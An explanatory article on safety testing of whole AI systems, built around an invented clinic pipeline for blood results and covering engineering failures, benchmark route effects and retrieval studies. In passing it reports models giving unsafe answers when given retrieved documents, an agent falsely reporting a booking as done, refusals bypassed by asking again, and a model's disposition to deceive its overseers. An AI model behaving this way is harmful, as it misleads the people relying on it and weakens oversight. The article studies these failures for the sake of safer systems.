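# Safety testing of whole AI systems, from source data to downstream actions

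## The parts of an AI system before and after the model

An artificial intelligence (AI) model is a program that has learned from examples how to turn an input, such as a page of text, into an output, such as an answer. In everyday use, other software usually gathers the data the model reads, and further software acts on the model's output, perhaps by saving a record or sending a message. Safety testing of a whole AI system means checking this entire chain for ways it could hurt people. A model can pass every test its maker runs and still give a patient the wrong advice because a laboratory's computer sent it the wrong number.

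Testing a whole AI system for safety requires names for its parts and for what goes wrong in them. Engineers, regulators and AI researchers already have such names, but their terms sometimes conflict.

### The model core and what surrounds it

The boundary between a model and a system is not fully settled. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 896 academic papers and more than 80 documents from regulators, standards bodies and others. It found 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms but only 43 of "AI model" and related terms, and many definitions of a model described it only by its place in a system. The paper proposes a narrow definition, in which a model consists of its trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and its architecture (the computation that applies those numbers to an input). Together, the parameters and architecture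 form the model core.

An AI system is the model plus everything that feeds it data and everything that acts on its output. *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), a guide from Singapore's AI safety institute, describes the model as the engine and the system as the complete product around it. Legal definitions are a little narrower. The EU's AI Act (European Commission, *Article 3*) treats input as something a system receives, so a lawyer might place a data supplier outside the system. A safety tester has good reason to include the supplier's data, because a wrong number does the same damage whether or not the law counts its source as part of the system.

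A few terms cover most of what surrounds the model in current products. A prompt is the text that the model receives for one run. The system prompt is the part that contains the developer's standing instructions, which come before any user input. Retrieval searches a store of documents or records and adds the results to the model's input. A tool is a program that the model can call to read information or to change something, such as a calendar. Memory is information that the system saves from earlier sessions and gives to the model again later. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, uses "context engineering" to mean choosing everything that goes into the input, including prompts.

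An agent is a model that chooses and calls tools over several steps to complete a task. The European Commission notes that the word has no legal definition, though a typical agent counts as an AI system because it has some form of interface. According to Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, evaluating an agent means evaluating the model together with the software that runs its tool calls.

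A trace is the step-by-step record of one run, including its inputs, model calls, tool calls and results. The end state is what databases, files and messages contain after the run. Anthropic illustrates the difference with a flight-booking agent. The trace may end with a message that the flight is booked even though the database contains no reservation.

Sun and colleagues define the core as the components of a system that consist of trained parameters, plus the architecture, because the parameters compute nothing without it. This definition excludes system prompts, retrieval databases and the temperature setting, which controls how much chance enters the choice of each word. It includes adapters, which are small sets of extra trained parameters that a developer attaches to a finished model. Filters that screen inputs or outputs can be inside or outside the core, since some are lists of rules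 and others contain trained parameters of their own.

Companies' own documents do not always distinguish the model from the system around it. For example, Google DeepMind's model card for Gemini 3 Pro also covers product-level safety filtering. A safety score reported for a model may therefore describe the model combined with product safeguards, and may not apply when another firm builds on the model alone.

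A stage is one part of the chain through which data passes. An interface is the point where one stage passes data to the next, including its format and assumptions. How finely to divide the chain is a choice. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) describes a system as a set of components, each of which is another system, down to the level where further detail is no longer of interest.

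### One blood test result, from the laboratory to the text message

In an invented example, a clinic's AI assistant handles 1,000 blood test results a day. The laboratory measures one patient's blood potassium at 6.3 millimoles per litre. A normal value is roughly between 3.5 and 5, and too much potassium can disturb the heart's rhythm. The clinic requires anyone with a value of 6.0 or more to return for a repeat test the same day.

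1. The laboratory feed receives the reading from the measuring instrument. It turns the reading into a message with fixed fields (patient number, test, value, unit, time of sample) and passes the message to the patient record.
2. The patient record receives the message, matches the patient number and files the value beside the older ones. It passes on a signal that a new result has arrived.
3. Retrieval receives the signal and searches the record. It picks out the new value, the last three potassium values and the patient's current medicines, rewrites them as a short block of text, and places the text in the model's input.
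4. The model core receives that text, the system prompt with the same-day rule in it, and any notes from memory. It turns all this into a request to the booking tool for today's free appointments.
5. The booking tool receives the request, reads the appointments database and returns three free times. The model core runs again, with the times added to its input, and produces a second request: book 15:40, repeat test, potassium 6.3. The tool converts this request into a new row for the database.
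6. The appointments database receives the row, stores it and marks 15:40 as taken. It passes the row to the notification workflow, a program that carries out fixed steps whenever a new booking appears.
7. The notification workflow receives the row and fills in two templates. It sends a text to the patient with the time, and an alert to the nurse with the time and the potassium value.

The number 6.3 starts as a reading and then appears in a message, a record, a prompt, a booking and an alert. Each interface relies on assumptions. Filing the value correctly in the record depends on the feed using the usual unit. Retrieval treats the last result to arrive as the last sample the clinic took, which is wrong whenever the laboratory sends a delayed result. The workflow relies on the patient's phone number being current. The patient sees only a text about an appointment at 15:40.

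### Direction belongs to the step

For a given step, upstream means before the model core in the flow of data, and downstream means after it. The definitions specify a step because many components sit on both sides of the model core. In the clinic, the model core's second run takes in the list of free times and puts out a booking. The list comes from the appointments database and the booking goes into it, so the database is both upstream and downstream for that run. Avižienis and colleagues describe the general case, in which one system can both provide a service to another and receive one from it, in turn or at the same time.

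A team that classifies the database as an output will check that new bookings arrive correctly but may never check whether the free times the database supplies are up to date.

Memory is both downstream and upstream of the model, which may read a note days after writing it. Suppose the patient replies to Tuesday's text that she cannot come before noon today, and the assistant saves the note "cannot come before noon". On Tuesday the note is an output. When another result arrives for her on Friday, the note is part of the input. Nobody has changed it, but because it omits "today", it now rules out every morning appointment.

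### Two other meanings of upstream and downstream

"Upstream" and "downstream" have other uses in AI safety. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, apply them to two kinds of safety work. Upstream safety deals with what a general model can do wherever people use it, such as whether it could help someone develop a biological weapon or could evade human control. Downstream safety deals with a product in its setting. For example, a humanoid robot in a care home needs limits on the force it applies to frail residents, while in a factory the most important safeguard may be a way to disable its autonomy before maintenance staff start work. This distinction is between general and specific questions and doesn't depend on the order in which data moves.

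In the other, commercial meaning, the firm that supplies a model is upstream of the firm that builds on it. The European Commission's text of the AI Act defines a "downstream provider" as a provider of an AI system that integrates a model, even if that provider made the model itself. The European Union amended the Act's definitions in July 2026 but left this one unchanged. *An AI System Evaluation Framework for Advancing AI Safety* (Xia, Lu and colleagues, 2024) divides the supply chain more finely, distinguishing the producer of AI technology, the provider of a product, the partner who contributes data or integration work, and the deployer who makes the system available to its users.

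The clinic's laboratory feed is classified differently under each meaning of "upstream" and "downstream". In the flow of data, it is upstream of the model. In McDermid and colleagues' sense, a wrong value from the feed is a question of downstream safety, because the danger depends on what this particular clinic does with potassium results. In the commercial sense, the laboratory is neither upstream nor downstream, because it doesn't supply a model or build anything on one. Below, both terms refer to the flow of data unless otherwise stated.

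### Fault, failure and harm

A fault is something wrong in a stage. A failure occurs when the stage does not do its job. A harm is the injury or loss that someone suffers. McDermid and colleagues give a sticking valve as an example of a fault. Their example of a hazard, a situation that could lead to harm, is the wrong dose rate from a syringe pump. Avižienis and colleagues add an error between fault and failure, which they define as the part of a system's state that may go on to cause a failure. For example, a bug in the feed (a fault) might put a wrong value into the patient record (an error). For the clinic, the failure comes only when the assistant books the wrong appointment, or none.

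None of these has to lead to the next. Suppose the feed cuts off patient names after 40 characters, but no patient of the clinic has a longer name. The feed delivers every result correctly, and Avižienis and colleagues call such a fault dormant. It becomes active when a patient with a longer name registers.

Likewise, a failure does not always cause harm. If the notification workflow does not send the patient's text on Tuesday, it has failed, but the alert still reaches the nurse, who phones the patient, and the patient arrives at 15:40.

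Harm can also occur when every stage works as its designers intended. If the clinic had set its threshold at 6.5, the assistant would have read 6.3 correctly, applied the rule correctly and booked nothing. Safety engineers discuss such cases as problems of "safety of the intended function". McDermid and colleagues trace this concern to the spread of autonomous machines; earlier practice had mostly assumed that a system working as intended was safe. Avižienis and colleagues would still call the missed booking a failure, because they judge a system against its purpose. In their terms, a written rule that describes that purpose badly is a fault in the specification.

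### Loud and silent faults

A loud fault produces a signal, such as an error message, while a silent fault delivers wrong or incomplete data in the expected format with no error message. If the connection to the laboratory breaks and the clinic's software reports it, the fault is loud, and someone can telephone the laboratory. If the feed instead sends the patient's value from last month, 4.4, under today's date, the fault is silent. The data has the expected format and 4.4 is an ordinary potassium value, so the assistant books nothing and the patient hears nothing. Patients with normal results also hear nothing, so the clinic sees no sign that anything went wrong.

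In older engineering work, Avižienis and colleagues separate signalled from unsignalled failures, which is close to the distinction between loud and silent faults. But they use "silent failure" to mean that a system delivers no output at all. A feed that stops sending messages is a silent failure in their sense, even though it is a loud fault if an alarm reports the missing messages. They also observe that the detection mechanism can fail, by raising a false alarm or by missing a real loss of service.

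Singapore AISI lists three ways tools can fail: they become unavailable, return malformed output, or return unexpected output. An unavailable tool is usually easy to notice, and so is malformed output if the next stage checks the format. An unexpected value in the correct format will pass that check. Detection also depends on the design of the interface. When the clinic's booking tool returns an empty list of free times, the day may be full, or the search may have stopped halfway. The model core receives the same empty list in both cases unless the tool marks the difference.

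## Whether safety belongs to the model or to the whole system

Much work on AI safety assumes that safety is a property of a model, which a developer can build in, measure and confirm before release. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, disputed this in March 2024 in *AI safety is not a model property*, an essay in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil. They argued that, with a few exceptions, a safety question has no clear meaning until someone specifies where and how people will use the model. The clinic can rely on its supplier's tests if safety belongs to the model core, but those tests cover only one of the seven stages in the chain from the laboratory to the text message.

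### The argument and its premises

The case for the whole system rests on three premises.

1. A use of AI is safe if it causes no unacceptable harm.
2. Whether it causes harm depends on what goes into the model, what comes out, and what people and software then do with the output.
3. What goes in, and what happens to the output, can change while the model stays the same.

It follows that a test of the model alone cannot establish that a use is safe.

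The field has never agreed on a definition of safety, and *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) reports no consensus even on which research topics count as AI safety. If a safe model is defined as one that refuses to explain how to build a bomb, a test of the model alone could show whether it is safe. But patients and regulators want to know the risk of injury, which traditional safety engineering judges in context. McDermid and colleagues call this downstream safety.

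In the clinic, whether an output causes harm depends on the inputs and on how the output is handled later. "Book nothing" is the right output for a patient whose potassium is 4.4 but a dangerous one for a patient at 6.3. Even a refusal can cause harm, because it leaves the patient at 6.3 without a repeat test. Sending every result to the nurse would be safer only if the nurse could read 1,000 alerts a day.

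The first flight of Europe's Ariane 5 rocket, in 1996, is the classic case of a component staying the same while its surroundings change. Nancy Leveson describes it in *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents*. The rocket exploded about 40 seconds after its flight sequence began. Its guidance software came from Ariane 4, where it had worked well. The software stored horizontal velocity in a 16-bit number, which was large enough for any value Ariane 4 could reach. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times faster, and the number overflowed. The main guidance computer and its backup both shut down, as their designers intended after an error.

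Leveson concludes that safe use in one environment provides no information about safety in another. That seems too strong, because experience from the old environment is evidence about whatever conditions the two share. But it is hard to know how far they overlap. On Ariane 5, nobody could check this against the requirements because the partners had agreed to leave the new rocket's trajectory out of them.

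Even a perfect test of the model would not establish that the whole system is safe. If the test covered every possible input and found every output correct, it still would not show which inputs the model will receive in use. Suppose two clinics use the same model, but the laboratory feed sends an outdated value in 1 of every 1,000 results at the first clinic and 20 of every 1,000 at the second. The model's score is the same at both clinics, but patients at the second are exposed to outdated values 20 times as often.

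### A spacecraft whose parts worked

Controllers permanently lost contact with NASA's Mars Polar Lander when it reached Mars on 3 December 1999. The *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000), from JPL, the NASA laboratory that managed the programme, gives an early shutdown of the descent engines as the probable cause.

Each of the lander's three legs carried a magnetic sensor that signalled contact with the ground. The software had to stop the engines within 50 milliseconds of touchdown, because a later shutdown could tip the lander over. The legs unfolded about 1,500 metres above the surface, and the jolt made the sensors send a brief false signal. Engineers knew about this signal, which lasted between 5 and 33 milliseconds on average in tests.

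The software read each sensor 100 times a second and treated two contact readings in a row as a landing. A false signal of 20 milliseconds or more always produced two such readings, and the software stored the result. At 40 metres it began to act on the sensor data. It first checked for sensors stuck in the "contact" position and found none, since the jolt had long passed. But the stored result remained, so the software switched off the engines. The lander would have hit the ground at about 22 metres per second.

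In this account, the sensors behaved as engineers expected, the engines obeyed the command, and the software met its written requirements. A higher-level document forbade using the sensor data until the lander was close to the ground, but that rule was missing from the requirements engineers wrote for the software. Whether the software "worked" therefore depends on which document it is judged against. Leveson found the same pattern in most of the five spacecraft accidents she studied, where components that met their specifications combined to cause the accident. The hazard analysis method she teaches in *STPA Handbook* assumes that accidents can happen this way.

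The case has limits as evidence. The lander sent no data during its descent, so JPL could not rule out other causes, although its review board had little doubt about this one. Testing the whole craft would not necessarily have helped, either. The requirement was missing from the software document, so nobody tested it at the level of the part or the system. Before the landing, a team of more than 50 experts had listed a false touchdown signal as a possible cause of failure, but the builder's description of the software reassured them. The project lacked a test that fed real signals from unfolding legs into the real software. Engineers later unfolded the legs of a similar lander twice, and each time at least one signal lasted long enough to have stopped the engines.

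The lander's software had a specification, so engineers could at least check whether the software met it. The problem is harder for language models because nobody has written a complete specification of what a general language model should do with every input. A developer who reports that a model passed its tests is therefore making a weaker claim than the lander's engineers could make.

### One model through two routes

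*What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues, August 2026) measured how much a language model's score depends on its surroundings in one widely used product. The study put the same questions to OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Instant through the public ChatGPT website, without logging in, and through the application programming interface (API), which lets other software use the model. Evaluators usually test through the API, while most people use the website, which adds its own system prompt and moderation.

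They ran each route with web search on and off, which made four conditions. The 401 questions came from two multiple-choice tests. BBQ tests for social bias, for example by asking whether a grandfather or his grandson was uncomfortable using a phone when the text doesn't indicate which. SafetyBench covers seven categories of safety. The researchers asked every question three times in each condition, all within one week, and collected 4,812 responses.

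| Test and search setting | Correct through the API | Correct on the website |
|---|---|---|
| BBQ, search off | 81.9% | 79.1% |
| BBQ, search on | 77.8% | 75.9% |
| SafetyBench, search off | 88.5% | 85.9% |
| SafetyBench, search on | 80.6% | 84.4% |

The cleanest comparison is between the API runs, where only the search setting changed. On SafetyBench, wrong answers rose from 11.5% to 19.4%, an increase of about two-thirds. A firm that chose the model for its 88.5% score and then switched on search would have had a system that scored 80.6% with the same model. The difference between the API and the website was smaller. On BBQ it could have been due to chance. On SafetyBench the API did better with search off and the website did better with search on, so no fixed correction would turn an API score into a website score.

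Language models also vary from run to run, so the difference between the two routes could have been chance. On the website with search on, 21.2% of BBQ questions did not get the same answer all three times. Encarnación and colleagues therefore compared pairs of answers and found that two answers from different routes disagreed more often than two from the same route, on both tests and in both search settings. Chance variation therefore does not explain the whole gap. With search on, the two routes shared only 4% of the web pages they cited for the same questions.

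A multiple-choice score does not directly measure harm. The website differs from the API in several ways at once, so the effect of the system prompt cannot be separated from that of moderation. The only evidence that both used the same underlying model is OpenAI's naming. The results come from one model family and two tests, which is too few to estimate how much scores change in general.

One of the paper's conclusions goes further than its data. The researchers argue that a safeguard is useless if a user can get past it by asking again. That is reasonable as a principle, but they observed only six refusals, to four questions about age, religion or ethnicity, which is weak evidence about how a model handles dangerous requests. The scores in the table support the more modest claim that a result measured through one route with search off may not hold for the product people use.

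### Hazards that travel with the model

Some hazards do belong to the model itself. If a model can guide someone through growing a dangerous pathogen, every product built on it contains that knowledge. The same is true of a disposition to deceive the people who oversee it. One product may filter dangerous answers, but anyone with a copy of the model can run it without the filter. Testing the clinic's booking chain would not show whether the model has dangerous knowledge about pathogens, so someone has to test the model itself.

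This objection is correct, but the argument above still holds because its conclusion concerns what a model test can establish alone. Cullen O'Keefe's *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024), a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, similarly argues that some safety measures make sense at the level of the model and others at the level of the system or its deployment, and that blanket statements against either are unhelpful. This is a claim about where to act, and it is compatible with the claim that no model test can show that a particular use is safe.

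The two sides are closer than their titles suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor limit their essay mainly to misuse and think the argument applies less strongly to accidents and bias. They also accept exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which a model should refuse to make because they are harmful however they are used. The essay first listed nonconsensual intimate images as another exception, but Narayanan and Kapoor withdrew that example after a reader pointed out that a model cannot tell whether the person pictured has consented.

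The remaining disagreement is about how many such exceptions there are, and biology is the hard case. The essay argued that information about pathogens was already on the internet, that the difficult part was laboratory work, and that a model could avoid helping with that work only by refusing all bioengineering requests. The strength of this argument depends on how much a model adds to what a search engine provides, which changes as models improve. If a model can coach a beginner through the laboratory steps, it supplies the difficult part. Only capability tests can show whether a model can do this, and the essay itself recommends such tests as an early warning.

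Model tests can readily show that a model has an ability, since one clear success is enough. Showing that an ability is absent is harder, because the testers may have prompted the model poorly, and the surrounding system may supply what the model lacks. For example, the clinic's model cannot book an appointment until someone connects it to the booking tool.

A model test can also give an error rate, as long as the inputs in use resemble those in the test. If a model makes no mistakes on 1,000 randomly chosen test cases, the usual statistical rule puts its true error rate below about 3 in 1,000, with 95% confidence. For the clinic, which handles 1,000 inputs a day, that allows up to about three wrong decisions a day. If 20 of those inputs are of a kind that the test never included, the test doesn't limit the error rate on them. In the worst case, the model gets all 20 wrong, plus 0.3% of the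 other 980, or about 23 wrong decisions a day.

### Would a better model notice bad input?

One could reply that the model should catch the bad input itself, as an experienced doctor might question a strange result. A sufficiently capable model could often do this. If the feed sends a potassium of 63 instead of 6.3, a good model should flag the value because no living patient has one that high.

However, no improvement in the model can enable it to distinguish between identical inputs. Suppose 900 of the clinic's 1,000 daily inputs look exactly alike to the model, each showing a normal potassium value under today's date. In 898 of them, the record is true and the right action is to book nothing. In the other two, the feed has sent an old value, and the patient's current potassium is above 6.0, so they need a repeat test today.

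Because the inputs are identical, the model must respond to them in the same way. If it books nothing, it is wrong for two patients. If it books everyone, it is wrong for 898. Adding chance doesn't help. Let *p* be the share of all cases in which the record is true, *q* the share in which it is outdated, and *r* the probability that the model books an appointment when it receives this input. Its error rate on these cases is then

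*r* × *p* + (1 − *r*) × *q*.

This is a weighted average of *p* and *q*, so it can't be lower than the smaller of the two. Here *p* is 0.898 and *q* is 0.002, so the model must get at least 2 cases in 1,000 wrong.

The proof gives every mistake equal weight, but a missed case of dangerous potassium is much worse than an unnecessary blood test. If the clinic considers it 1,000 times worse, two missed cases count as 2,000 and the unnecessary tests as 898, so booking everyone for a test becomes the better policy. A good model can make that trade-off well, but it still has to make one of the two mistakes.

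Real inputs are seldom exactly alike. When the feed repeats last month's 4.4, retrieval also places the patient's earlier values in the input, so 4.4 appears twice. The repetition is only a weak clue, because a healthy patient can easily have the same value two months running. The proof extends to such cases by taking the smaller of the two frequencies for each possible input text and adding these numbers together. Statisticians call the total the Bayes error. A better model can use every clue and come closer to this error rate, but it cannot go below it. Experiments with faulty tools can test whether current models use the clues to bad data.

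Only another source of information lowers the floor. For example, the clinic could give the model access to the laboratory's log of when it took each sample, which would show that an old value was old. The source has to be independent of the fault. A tool that looks up the patient record again would return the same 4.4, and a nurse who sees only that record would be no more able than the model to detect the problem.

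Narayanan and Kapoor's main example of misuse has the same structure. A marketer and a fraudster can both ask for an email that urges the reader to click on a link. The fraudster's email is malicious because of the web page behind the link, which the model has no access to. The model must therefore either write both emails and help the fraudster or refuse both and fail the marketer. The proof also accounts for exceptions such as requests for sexual images of children. Hardly anyone has a legitimate reason to make such a request, so the smaller of the two frequencies is close to zero and a flat refusal turns away almost no legitimate users.

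For fraud, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend defences such as email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses, which can examine links. They also expect a developer to have more success reviewing an account's whole history afterwards than judging each request as it arrives, because hundreds of requests contain more information than one.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, distinguish "safe AI", which means making the model itself trustworthy, from "safe use of AI", which means building a system that stays safe when the model is wrong. As AI takes over more of a product's functions, developers tend to focus on the model. Bloomfield and Rushby think this is backwards. They would treat the model as an untrusted black box and rely mainly on a separate check around it, which might be ordinary software or another AI system that works differently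 from the first.

The proof adds a condition to this advice, because a checker that reads only what the model reads cannot reduce errors below the same floor. It can catch careless mistakes, such as a misread number, but it would need access to the laboratory's log to tell an outdated 4.4 from a current one.

Bloomfield and Rushby also call the alignment of opaque models an intractable problem. In their two-page position paper, they assert this more than they demonstrate it, and they advise developers to stop trying. The advice seems wrong for hazards that remain when a model is copied into another system, because that system may have no external checks at all. They give less weight to the most extreme of these hazards partly because, in October 2025, they considered human-level AI a distant prospect. That judgement has dated quickly, but their case for external checks in a product like the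 clinic's doesn't depend on it.

### Where the system ends

If safety belongs to the whole system, someone has to define where that system begins and ends, because nobody can test everything that affects the outcome. The clinic's chain starts at the laboratory feed, but the feed depends on a measuring instrument, and the instrument depends on the factory that made it. At the other end, the patient needs a working phone and a way to get to the clinic.

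The argument requires only that some things outside the model affect harm, so a vague system boundary doesn't refute it. The model's boundary is vague too, since a safety filter could be counted as part of the model or as separate from it. But the choice of boundary has consequences. Leveson's book *Engineering a Safer World* describes how accident investigators trace causes backwards and stop at a largely arbitrary point. They may stop at a familiar kind of event, at one that somebody knows how to correct, or where the next step would embarrass the organisation.

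One of the book's examples is the DC-10 airliner. In June 1972 a cargo door opened in flight over Windsor, Ontario. Part of the passenger floor collapsed, damaging the control cables that ran through it, but the pilot managed to land. The manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, blamed the incident entirely on the baggage handler who had closed the door. It set out to prevent handlers from forcing the door shut but did not treat the floor as part of the problem, although investigators had recommended changes to the aircraft's design. In March 1974 a cargo door opened on another DC-10, near Paris. The floor collapsed again, and 346 people died.

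In *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023), an early attempt to look past the model, Weidinger and colleagues drew a very wide boundary, with three layers to evaluate: what a system can do, what happens when people use it, and how it affects society once its use is widespread. Encarnación and colleagues place their own study in this tradition. The third layer matters for governments and large developers, but a clinic with one AI assistant can do little to measure it. Bloomfield and Rushby give a reason not to ignore it entirely. As people come to rely on an AI system, it becomes part of how they work, and the real boundary ends up wider than its designers expected. Nurses who trust the alerts may stop reading the results themselves.

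A tester can draw a defensible boundary around the system by starting from a particular harm and including every stage where a plausible change would alter whether that harm occurs, no matter who owns the stage. If the harm is a missed case of high potassium, the laboratory feed belongs inside the boundary. The clinic cannot inspect the laboratory's software, but it can send a false value through its own end of the feed and see what happens. The boundary can stop where the tester can write down an assumption about what crosses it and can find out if that assumption fails.

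The phone network can stay outside the boundary on those terms, because the clinic assumes that a text arrives within an hour and delivery receipts show whether it did. If the receipts show that some texts take a day, the delay can cause the harm that the same-day rule is meant to prevent. The network then belongs inside the boundary, and the clinic has to test what its assistant does when a text arrives late.

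## Source data that is wrong, outdated or missing

The clinic's assistant cannot examine the patient, so all its information about her potassium comes from records that people and machines produced. An error in those records reaches the model as ordinary input. The problem is older than language models. In 2021, Nithya Sambasivan and colleagues at Google interviewed 53 AI practitioners and found that 92% had experienced at least one "data cascade", in which an early flaw in the data caused damage much later. That study dealt mainly with training data. An assistant like the clinic's also reads new data on every run, so a flaw can enter long after training.

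### Six faults in a record

Suppose a patient's potassium today is 6.3, high enough for a same-day repeat test. The table shows how six kinds of fault would appear to the assistant.

| Fault | What the assistant receives | Any sign of it in the input? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong value, which was never true of her | 5.3 under today's date | Only if her earlier values make 5.3 surprising |
| Outdated value, which was true once | Last month's 4.4 under today's date | Only the repetition of 4.4, a weak clue |
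| Missing record | Nothing | There is no input |
| Record attached to the wrong person | Another patient's 4.1 under her number | Only if it clashes with her earlier values |
| Changed unit or field name | 24.6, or a blank | Usually |
| Changed population | The correct 6.3 | None in any single input |

An outdated value and a missing record can look alike in the patient's file, because 4.4 is the newest number in both cases. If today's result never arrived, 4.4 still has last month's date, so anyone who checks can see that it is old. If the feed sent 4.4 under today's date, the date is wrong too. A missing result also means no run takes place, however good the model is, because each run in the clinic starts when a new result arrives.

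Filing a result under the wrong patient number can harm two people. The patient whose result was 6.3 is not contacted, and a healthy person gets a text telling her to come in today.

A change of unit is easier to notice for some tests than for others. A potassium of 6.3 millimoles per litre equals 24.6 milligrams per decilitre, and no living patient has a potassium of 24.6 millimoles per litre, so the mistake stands out. For vitamin D, the two common units differ by a factor of only 2.5. A result of 30 is adequate in nanograms per millilitre but low in nanomoles per litre, and a model cannot infer the unit from the number alone. If the laboratory instead renames the "potassium" field to "K", the feed may find no field with the old name and record a blank.

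A system can fail when its population changes, even if every record is correct. Suppose the clinic takes over the patients of a kidney unit, where high potassium is common, and results of 6.0 or more rise from 5 a day to 40. No single record looks unusual. But the clinic keeps only 15 same-day appointments free, based on its old patients, so 25 people a day who need a repeat test cannot get a same-day appointment.

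### When retrieval misses the right document

Correct records help only if the right ones reach the model. Suppose the hospital has changed the patient's medicines, and its letter from June lists a drug that raises potassium. Retrieval can go wrong in four ways:

- The letter is absent, because the hospital never sent it.
- The letter is in the record, but the search does not find it, perhaps because it is a scanned image with no searchable text.
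- The search finds a letter from March, which the June letter has superseded.
- The June letter is in the model's input, but the model ignores it and relies on something else there.

All four can produce the same wrong answer. A tester can narrow down the cause by putting the June letter directly into the model's input, with nothing else. If the answer is still wrong, the model is failing to use the letter. If the answer is right, the tester can check whether the record contained the letter.

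*RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) used this method on five small open models. ("RAG" stands for retrieval-augmented generation, which means answering with the help of retrieved documents.) On 1,000 harmless questions, the models answered correctly 4% to 10% of the time without documents and 82% to 92% when given the document containing the answer. When the researchers mixed in distracting documents, accuracy fell to between 20% and 33%. The mixed setting also limited how much text containing the answer the models received, so distraction may not explain the whole fall. Still, checking that a clinic's search found the right letter does not show that the model used it.

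### Harmless documents and unsafe answers

Retrieval can also change a model's behaviour when the documents contain no errors. An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, put 5,592 harmful questions to 11 language models with and without retrieval. In the main retrieval setting, the prompt included the five paragraphs from English Wikipedia that a search program ranked most relevant, with an instruction to use only those. Another model judged whether each response was unsafe. Eight of the 11 models gave unsafe responses much more often with retrieval. For Llama-3-8B, the rate rose from 0.3% to 9.2%.

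Dangerous text in Wikipedia is the obvious suspect, but only 5.3% of the retrieved sets of paragraphs contained a harmful answer. With harmless sets, Llama-3-8B still gave unsafe responses 7.9% of the time, compared with 31.5% for harmful sets. Weighting each rate by how often that kind of set came up gives the total:

0.947 × 7.9% + 0.053 × 31.5% ≈ 9.2%.

The harmless sets account for about 7.5 of those 9.2 percentage points, or more than four-fifths of the unsafe responses.

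An and colleagues read a sample of these responses and found that some models used harmless facts in harmful ways, for example by turning a document about police GPS trackers into advice on escaping pursuit. Others added dangerous information from outside the documents, despite the instruction to use only the documents. The researchers suspect that models responded this way because requests to summarise sources don't resemble the requests developers train them to refuse, but they did not test this.

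The effect varied widely across models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave unsafe responses 0.7% of the time when given harmless documents. Gemma-7B also seemed safe, but it refused 22% of harmless questions, so its low rate of unsafe responses partly reflected poor use of the documents.

Indira Saravanan and Fraser tested the explanation more directly by varying the documents while keeping the same 346 harmful questions. In all five models, unsafe answers were most common when a document contained the answer and least common when the documents were random, so a longer input does not weaken refusals by itself. When the documents were on the right topic but lacked the answer, three models gave unsafe answers at roughly their normal rate or below, a fourth gave slightly more, and Qwen-2.5-7B gave clearly more. Harmless documents therefore seem to weaken refusals in only some models, which narrows the earlier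 finding.

The numbers may not apply to the clinic's model, because most models in the two studies are small, all are well behind current ones, and neither study tested a finished product with its own filters. But a supplier's refusal score is measured on a particular kind of input, and the clinic can repeat the test with its own documents included with little effort.

### Tracing an error to its origin

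Once someone notices a wrong number, they have to find out where it came from. *DataTrace* (Kwok, Lin and Luo, 2027; released November 2026) tested whether AI agents can do this. The researchers assembled 83 working data systems in which they could plant a known fault, rerun the software and record the resulting symptom.

In their main example, a company's dashboard shows daily revenue of $124 million when the correct figure is $127 million. No program reports an error. Because a date is off by one day, the system is still using the previous day's exchange rates. Those rates convert payments into dollars, the payments feed a revenue table, and the table feeds the dashboard.

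The agent starts with the symptom and must name the faulty object. It can inspect tables, run queries, read logs and trace which table feeds which. The researchers planted the fault, so they know the right answer and a path of evidence that leads to it. They check whether the agent named the right object and, separately, whether it inspected at least half of the path. For example, an agent might correctly blame the exchange rates after reading only the dashboard figure and a log, without inspecting enough of the path.

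Seven leading models each attempted 64 tasks twice. They found the right origin 48% of the time on average, with rates ranging from 19.5% for Gemini 3.5 Flash to 68.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On average, 18% of a model's correct answers lacked enough evidence. These models were available by early July 2026, so newer ones may do better. The stronger models coped fairly well with duplicated records and wrong date limits, but all seven had difficulty with missing values and renamed columns, both of which have counterparts in the clinic's feed.

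Agents gave 75 correct answers without enough evidence, all for loud faults, where they had an explicit failure to work from. All 105 correct answers for silent faults had enough evidence. Further tests by Kwok and colleagues suggest that agents sometimes guess the cause from the wording of the error. Silent faults give no such hint, so agents have to look for evidence.

DataTrace is easier than the job at the clinic because its prompt tells the agent that the system contains a planted fault and lists the possible kinds, so the agent doesn't have to notice that something is wrong. The company in the example also expected a specific figure, $127 million, whereas nobody at the clinic expects a potassium of 6.3 when the record shows 4.4.

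Agents also overlooked written clues. In one run, GPT-5 identified the type of fault but attributed it to the wrong table. It never opened an incident report that described the missing link.

### The strike on the school in Minab

Press accounts of a far more serious case also mention an overlooked note. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh school in the southern city of Minab. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) puts the death toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children. According to Human Rights Watch, Iranian authorities told the New York Times that it was at least 175. The school stood on land that had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard naval base. Commercial satellite images show walls between the school and the base by about 2017 and play markings on the ground in 2018.

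A UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that US forces carried out the strike. It also concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact (Gulf News, *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*). The White House and the State Department rejected the mission's report, and the US government has not publicly accepted responsibility.

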